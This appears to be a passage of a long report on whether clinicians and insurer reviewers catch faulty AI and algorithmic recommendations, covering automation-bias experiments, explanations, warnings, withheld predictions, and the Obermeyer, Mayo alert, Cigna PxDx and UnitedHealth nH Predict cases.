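Laws that require human review depend on the reviewer noticing bad recommendations. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do this by giving them AI advice that the researchers knew was wrong. Clinicians stop most recommendations that are plainly dangerous, but they accept many plausible wrong ones, and experience only partly protects them. Nearly all of these experiments measure whether a clinician catches a wrong answer in a single case. Very few come close to testing whether a clinician would recognize a pattern of bias across cases, and their results are less encouraging.

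### The 2023 experiments

In the best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They were right about 73% of the time without AI, and predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points.

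The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. These models' predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to about 62%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

An average can hide these two effects because they offset each other. Suppose a hospital uses a model that is sound for most patients but biased for those over 80, who make up 10% of its cases. If the trial's figures held there, accuracy would rise by 2.9 points for 90% of patients and fall by 11.3 points for those over 80. The hospital would measure an overall gain of about 1.5 points, even though diagnoses for its oldest patients had become much less accurate.

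In the second influential experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

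The gap overstates how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with reading alone, because the correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists reach 80%. Even so, the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labeled wrongly.

### What later studies confirm

Later experiments with newer tools have mostly found the same thing, though many are small. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a 2025 study of nine readers, looked at false AI findings on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when the AI had marked a suspected aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. This is more reassuring about experts than the mammogram experiment, but it rests on 30 readings per group.

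Clinicians can also reach the right finding and still follow the wrong advice. In an October 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents classified breast images and then chose how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who had classified the image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. A wrong classification with the right management occurred in 4.3%. A hospital that asks reviewers to confirm a diagnosis therefore still needs a separate check of the treatment.

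How often doctors agree with a wrong AI is a crude measure of its influence, because some would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because hard cases cause errors by both doctors and software. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

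Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That is fair about the size of the effects, but their direction is much less doubtful. Wrong advice made clinicians perform worse in studies of chest disease, mammograms and brain scans, with both older prediction models and language models.

### When clinicians overrule the machine

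The strongest evidence that human review works comes from a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians each treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The ward had a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation. The recommendation was dangerous for two of the six patients.

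Physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. In half of the dangerous cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind, and these rarely worked.

This catch rate is probably higher than a hospital should expect. The dangerous doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have made them easier to stop. The physicians were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively.

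They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If a tool made 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them dangerous, physicians who behaved this way would stop about 17 dangerous ones and 284 safe ones. Where several doses are reasonable, stopping a safe one may do no harm. But a hospital that judged its reviewers by how often they disagree with the software would see 301 objections and could easily overestimate how well the reviewers tell good advice from bad.

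Clinicians also resist some less extreme wrong answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer exam-style questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%).

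Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's responses. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Sound advice has also helped in real care. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. If a hospital responded to the experiments on wrong advice by telling clinicians to distrust AI, it could lose such benefits.

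Clinicians already reject a lot of sound advice. In one randomized trial in Sánchez's review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians could have scored much higher by accepting more of the model's advice, so a reviewer's changes can make a recommendation worse as well as better.

Laboratory catch rates are an imperfect guide to catch rates in hospitals. In many of these experiments, a third or half of the AI's advice was wrong, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. Reviewers may be less alert in a hospital where one recommendation in 50 is faulty. But a physician with a real patient has more reason to be careful than someone completing an online survey. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, point out that controlled studies often use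 written cases or reading tasks, so it is uncertain how often wrong advice injures a patient.

### Do they notice that the tool itself is at fault?

Clinicians seem to be much better at catching a single wrong answer than at recognizing a fault in the tool itself, which shows only across many cases.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians notice when an AI becomes unreliable in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI, and told them it was 96% accurate. Its reliability was actually 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the second ten, 50% for the third ten and zero for the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different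 recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% to 58.3% in the last block, where the AI was always wrong. Only two answers were possible, so every mistake in that block was an agreement with the AI, and participants accepted about 42% of its wrong answers. Half of the participants recorded their own answers first, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not decline, so participants would have done better without the AI.

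Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a change. Average trust in the system fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants who classified the sounds before seeing the AI's answer lost confidence in their own judgment, although it had not worsened. The researchers tentatively suggest that the high advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

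The study is limited because more than a third of the participants were still students and the task involved one isolated sound with no patient to examine. A collapse to zero within 40 cases is also unusual. A real fault might be subtler and harder to notice, although clinicians who use a tool for months would have more time to notice it.

A person who works with a biased tool may adopt its bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe their earlier experiment, in which volunteers playing clinicians sorted tissue samples by color with help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. The task was easy to do well alone, but those who had worked with the AI went on making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. The volunteers were not clinicians and the disease was fictitious, but Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong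 and colleagues in which clinicians' own decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions.

If reviewers adopt a tool's biases, their approvals become weaker evidence that it is sound. A pharmacist who has read a thousand recommendations for blood-pressure drug A may come to consider A the obvious choice. She would then disagree with the tool less often, and the hospital might conclude that the tool had improved.

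Bias toward drug A is harder to notice than the faults in any of these experiments, because none of the recommendations for it is wrong. A physician with a good ear could have found the faults in Schlicker's study one at a time, but the only sign of bias toward drug A is that the same name keeps appearing. In one respect that sign is easier to spot, since counting names takes no medical skill. Researchers do not appear to have tested this with clinicians. The closest evidence is the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which most people did not notice an undisclosed push toward sponsored titles.

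### Explanations

Developers often propose that AI tools show their reasons so that clinicians can spot bad ones. In the 2023 trial, 226 of the clinicians saw an explanation with each prediction and 231 did not, according to The Hospitalist. The explanation was a heat map overlaid on the chest X-ray, showing which areas had most influenced the model. Clinicians who saw heat maps from the accurate model gained 4.4 points, compared with 2.9 without them.

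The heat maps did not keep the biased models from misleading clinicians, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. According to Jabbour, clinicians have to understand what a heat map implies about the model as well as the map itself. A bright patch over a bone could mean that the model is using age as a shortcut, but a doctor who does not know that models do this has little reason to interpret it that way.

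Later research on heat maps is no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that gain could be due to chance.

Language models can explain their recommendations in words, which doctors should find easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases each. Those who received GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Neither a diagnosis alone nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses clearly improved accuracy.

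Step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting GPT-4's errors, which weakens the apparent case for explanations. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they had read its step-by-step reasoning, and 30.6% of the time if they had received the diagnosis with at most a brief, faulty justification. However, GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%).

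The ranked list was the most misleading format. Radiologists followed its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. A list of alternatives looks like careful medical practice, so they may have assumed that somebody had already weighed the options.

Sources, another kind of explanation, had both good and bad effects in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. Physicians rated whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and they saw no support in its sources, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their right answer in only 8 of 23 cases.

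The researchers did not assign these ratings at random. Physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have rated its sources higher, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. The result still matters for the US rule that exempts software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. Physicians in this experiment did review the basis, and many accepted a wrong answer while believing the basis was sound, possibly because of that belief.

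### Making the clinician decide first

A second remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded her own. This is meant to make her check her thinking against the AI's answer instead of starting from it. In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, half of the participants classified each heart sound before they saw the AI's answer.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not help participants. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, those who judged first were 52.1% accurate, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Judging first did not help them notice the AI's decline either. When asked, eight of the 24 who judged first reported it, compared with ten of the other 24. The groups were too small to show that judging first is harmful, but the results do not support the idea that it protects against a failing tool.

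Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own, using AI advice that was mostly sound. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when they saw its analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with ordinary references and no AI. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

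In a sample of cases from the same trial, the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. This is probably because the AI's input in the first case included the physician's answer. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the physician's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the physician.

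Even if the clinician notices no bias, judging first leaves a record of what she would have done without the AI. Over a thousand cases, a hospital could see whether her changes after seeing the AI's recommendation run mostly in one direction, for example from drug B to drug A. In Everett's trial, judging first took roughly a minute more per case, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

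Warnings are easy to add, and the evidence for them is somewhat better. In a 2026 experiment, Vicente and Matute told one group of students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements mean the same thing, students who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias. In a second experiment, a general warning about possible errors and biases also reduced how much of the bias people picked up.

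The third experiment, however, added a group who did the task without AI, and they made fewer errors than people who had the AI and the warning. The warning reduced the harm from a biased tool but did not remove it. The participants were non-experts doing a simple color task, so the size of the effect may be quite different for doctors.

AI-literacy training for physicians has not solved the problem either. Sánchez's review includes a randomized trial in which a language model's incorrect advice still misled physicians who had received this training.

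The most promising result with doctors comes from a trial that included warnings about individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both kinds of information, it is unclear which one helped.

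The colored light came from averaging the ratings of three other language models. These models can recognize a planted clinical error, but they may share the tool's bias, as might a deviation model trained on the same records as the tool. In that case, the light would be green for a biased recommendation. A green light could also make a physician less careful than she would have been with no light, and the reported average does not rule this out.

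A hospital can at least stop promoting a tool's accuracy to the people who review its recommendations. Schlicker's participants read that the AI was 96% accurate. Based on Vicente and Matute's evidence, it would be safer to tell reviewers that such a tool is wrong in one case out of 25.

### Withholding doubtful advice

If clinicians cannot reliably reject wrong advice, a tool could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) found a benefit from this, but with simulated clinicians. Such simulations usually assume that when the AI gives no answer, clinicians decide exactly as they would if there were no AI.

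*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Like the 2023 trial, the study used written cases of respiratory failure, but its main results concerned treatment. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. The AI's prediction was wrong for some conditions. Half of the clinicians saw these wrong predictions, and the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

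On the conditions that the AI got wrong, the clinicians' performance was as follows.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong advice eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment, about 11 more went without it than if the hospital had no AI. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though each of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions for which the AI gave a prediction.

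Experience with clinical decision support may help. When the AI withheld its advice, the rate of missed treatment rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among the 78 who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare the two groups.

A real system would be worse than this one at choosing which predictions to withhold. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A hospital would have to rely on something like a deviation score, which misses some errors and flags some sound advice.

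This result matters for any trigger that holds back a recommendation until a person has looked at the case. A reviewer who sees the AI's advice may accept it when it is wrong, but a reviewer who doesn't see it may overlook a condition that needs treatment. A hospital that hides the advice could replace a vague message about deferring with a specific request, such as "please assess this patient for heart failure". Jabbour and colleagues did not test that wording, but they suggest that clinicians need clearer training to keep considering a condition when the AI gives no prediction.

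## What has human review caught in systems already in use?

Catch rates are rarely known outside experiments. Hospital and insurer records mostly show how often people agreed with the software or how fast they worked. For one system in everyday use, however, researchers compared the software's bias with the bias that remained after doctors made their decisions.

### A care program that ranked patients by cost

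Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use software to rank patients by need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using the 2013 to 2015 scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients.

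Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrollment. The hospital referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether each patient would benefit. Doctors were therefore supposed to decide whether to enroll about 42% of patients.

The algorithm was the cost-based kind that KFF described. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Cost seemed a reasonable substitute for need because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers record costs precisely, and the programs exist partly to save money. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated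 their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

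### How much the doctors corrected

The doctors could have undone some of this bias by enrolling patients who were sicker than their scores implied. About 1.3% of the sample enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues compared that group with groups of the same size simulated under other rules.

| Rule for choosing patients | Black share of the group | Group's share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
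| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health, ignoring the original score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The share of Black patients among those enrolled was 0.9 percentage points higher than a random draw would have produced, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the share by 8.6 points. By this comparison, the doctors closed about a tenth of the gap, though the paper does not give a single figure for this.

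The last column shows that the patients who enrolled had no more chronic conditions, as a group, than randomly chosen patients with the same scores. So the doctors' discretion seems to have done little to direct places to the sickest patients, whatever their race. Some of this may not be the doctors' fault, because enrollment also depended on where a patient's doctor practiced and whether the patient had continuous insurance, and the simulations could not account for every such factor.

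The number of referrals may also have mattered. The sample contained about 100,000 yearly scores, so roughly 42,000 fell between the two thresholds, but only about 1,300 patients enrolled from all score levels. Doctors who received so many referrals for so few places had little reason to study each one, although the paper does not report how much time they spent.

Even a careful doctor could see that her patient was ill but not that White patients were healthier on average than Black patients with the same score. This process never sent patients below the 55th percentile to a doctor, and the bias pushed some sick Black patients into that group.

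Researchers found the bias using a data set that combined patients' scores, costs and later health records. When they contacted the algorithm's maker, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried training the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This change reduced the bias far more than the doctors' case-by-case decisions did.

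The study covers one hospital's experience with a tool from a decade ago, and doctors might respond differently to newer software. Its comparison is the most useful part for a hospital today. To measure what review adds, a hospital needs the software's original recommendation, the final decision and an independent measure of what the patient needed. Most of the evidence from other deployed systems lacks at least one of these.

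### Fifty-one million alerts

Hospitals have far more data on how clinicians respond to ordinary software alerts than to AI recommendations. Most ordinary alerts follow fixed rules rather than using AI, but the data show what happens when busy clinicians have to check something many times a day.

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted 51,132,636 alert events in Mayo Clinic's hospitals from January to June 2023. About 3.7 million of these, or more than 20,000 a day, were interruptive, meaning that they broke into a clinician's work. The other 92.7% were passive notices or never appeared on a screen, so the total overstates the burden on staff.

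Staff overrode most of the alerts. The average override rate was 95.0% for the eight alerts that consistently produced the most overrides and 74.9% for most other alerts. Eleven of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The analysis excluded the warnings about interactions and allergies that appear when a doctor orders a drug, so these rates don't show how often staff dismissed the alerts most likely to prevent harm from a drug.

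A panel of more than thirty clinicians and technical staff then considered why people dismissed the most common alerts. The most frequent one reminded staff to verify the drugs a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action on 299,523 of those occasions. It often appeared because a physician had opened the patient's drug list before the pharmacist had finished checking it. Dismissing the alert was sensible in those cases because the pharmacist was going to finish the check anyway.

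More worrying, nurses overrode an alert about suicidal thoughts 98% of the time, or 138,720 times in six months. Diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list triggered it, even when the patient was in the hospital for something else, and nurses could not act from within the alert. Most of the dismissals were probably reasonable, but if only one in 1,000 concerned a patient in real danger, nurses dismissed about 139 valid warnings.

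A third alert warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking, and most of the rise came from one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic, but nurses at that site told the researchers that monitoring infection control was outside their job. The researchers recommended sending the alert only to infection-control administrators, whom it had originally served.

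### What an override rate can't show

These three alerts had similar override rates for different reasons, so the rate alone is weak evidence of whether the staff were careful. Suppose two nurses each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 50 matter. The first nurse reads every alert and acts on the 50 that matter. The second acts on 50 at random and dismisses the rest. Both have an override rate of 95%, but the first nurse's catch rate is 100% and the second's is about 5%, because on average only two or three of the alerts she picks will matter.

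The same problem affects the rate at which reviewers disagree with an AI tool. Hospitals that set a target for disagreement would make this worse, because reviewers could meet it by overriding harmless recommendations.

A change in the override rate can also mislead. The isolation alert's rate could have looked like a worrying sign of alert fatigue, but a change in masking policy was part of the cause. Mayo's executives could see such trends on dashboards, but the dashboards didn't show the causes, so the researchers had to interview the people who were dismissing the alerts.

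Review time is somewhat more informative than the override rate, because a reviewer who spends one second on a case cannot have read the patient's record. But a reviewer who spends ten minutes may still learn nothing from the case.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to refuse certain claims. Software checks whether the diagnosis code on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. In March 2023 two news organizations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, the reviews would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of nearly 60 full-time doctors over those two months.

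Cigna's internal dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes as the time for a prior authorization request, according to another ProPublica and Capitol Forum story. PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reposted the story. A former Cigna doctor recalled medical directors objecting that they could not handle those cases well in four minutes.

Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed PxDx refusals in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. An ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. Signing in batches made those claims worth refusing. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly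 $135 per refusal.

Cigna disputes much of this account. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, 94% of the claims in the process are paid automatically, and PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of all claims. Cigna says the review denies nobody care because it takes place after treatment, and that patients who use doctors in its network should not receive a bill. It also says the software only matches codes, without AI or algorithms, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match. Cigna told ProPublica it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

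The 94% figure covers the claims that software approved, so it doesn't show how carefully a doctor looked at the others. Cigna's better argument is that these refusals need little medical judgment, because a doctor's office that used the wrong code can correct it and be paid. If so, the medical director's signature adds almost nothing, and the refusal is in practice automatic.

Some cases did need judgment. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records did not show an earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to detect one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his file, which was enough to reveal the error, and found the test necessary. Cigna then paid.

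Cigna expected such corrections to be rare, estimating in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would produce 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000 unless a doctor's office resubmitted the claim.

Two Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* describes Cigna's later motion to dismiss a fourth version of the complaint. Cigna was still fighting the case in October 2026.

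### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's software raises a harder question because the company says its doctors review each case. The software, nH Predict, uses data on past patients to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans.

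Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment for care. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

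A reviewer should have been able to assess another plaintiff's case from the chart. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026), a law review note, recounts the complaint of Carol Clemens, who could not eat solid food, walk without help or speak more than a few words at a time. UnitedHealth stopped paying ten days after she entered a nursing facility, though her doctor had prescribed about three weeks more. It rejected her appeal a day after she filed it. She went home, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. These are allegations, and UnitedHealth may have evidence that changes this account. But federal law requires a different physician to handle the appeal, so if the complaint is accurate, two reviews failed to stop the refusal.

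#### The company's defense

In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients and may approve care but not refuse it. When coordinators cannot establish that care is necessary, they pass the case to one of about 122 medical directors. According to UnitedHealth, these physicians decide using Medicare's criteria and the patient's own record, without relying on nH Predict, software that the company says helps staff and families plan for discharge.

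UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. This is another way software can influence refusals without issuing them. If two similar patients have predicted stays of 14 and 21 days, and coordinators schedule their reviews accordingly, the first faces a possible refusal a week earlier. The medical director may judge each case soundly on the day she sees it without knowing that the prediction led to an earlier review for one of them. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their clinical judgment and have the final say on the dates.

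The plaintiffs' allegation about the coordinators' targets matters most for this question. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a goal for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the goal makes most sense as an average over many patients. A coordinator with that goal could extend one patient's stay but would have to shorten others to compensate. If the predictions were too short overall, her changes for individual patients would not correct that.

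#### Rising refusals and successful appeals

UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to figures from Senate investigators that Ziegler cites. The rise is a reason to look closely at the nH Predict software, but it doesn't show that the software caused it. UnitedHealth was automating other parts of the process at the same time. The company also says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which the figures may include. Some of the additional refusals may also have been correct.

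The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is weaker still. It comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. As with Medicare Advantage appeals in general, these reversals are little evidence of how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

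The reversals are still informative about the first review. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that Medicare Advantage plans overturned 97% of appealed refusals in cases naviHealth had processed. Patients may have sent better records with their appeals, and insurers may prefer paying to fighting over a small number of cases. Where neither explanation applies, the first reviewers refused care that a colleague with the same file would have approved.

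#### Where the case stands

In February 2025 a judge ruled that federal Medicare law barred most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let two continue, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reported. Both depend on UnitedHealth's contracts with its members, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court therefore has to determine who made the decisions, not whether each refusal was medically right. If a physician signed every refusal, the dispute may be mainly about how much review the promise required.

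The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how the nH Predict tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a great deal about how people used the predictions but have little means of testing whether the predictions were biased against some patients. The court left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

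Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set December 2027 as the earliest trial date and gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. At a hearing in September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides for a joint proposal on extensions, so the later dates may move. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

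## Where should the threshold be set, and how many cases can people review?

Mayo Clinic's nurses and Cigna's doctors had far more cases than they had time to examine. A hospital that sets its own threshold can avoid this by working out which reviews are worth doing and how many its staff can do properly.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a recommendation is faulty, and h the harm that a correction would avert. With no review, the expected harm is p × h. A reviewer whose catch rate is c removes that share of the harm, at a cost of r per review. A review is therefore worthwhile when

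p × h × c > r

Rearranged, the chance of a fault must exceed r ÷ (h × c), and that is the cut-off.

The cost r includes more than salary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten minutes of a pharmacist's time costs $15 and the delay costs the patient $5. She also wrongly overrules one in ten sound recommendations, at an average cost of $100 each, which adds about $10 and brings r to $30. If a correction averts $2,000 of harm and she catches 40% of faults, the cut-off is 30 ÷ (2,000 × 0.4), or 3.75%. Experiments have measured catch rates from about 20% to over 80%, and at 75% her cut-off would fall to 2%. If she still caught 40% of faults but overruled 29% of sound recommendations, as physicians did in the intensive-care simulation, r would rise to $49 and the cut-off to about 6%.

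Putting a dollar value on harm is the hardest step, but any cut-off a hospital chooses implies one. With the same pharmacist, a cut-off of 20% makes sense only if a correction is worth $375. The value of h also depends on later checks. If the dispensing pharmacy would catch half of the faults anyway, an earlier review averts only half as much harm.

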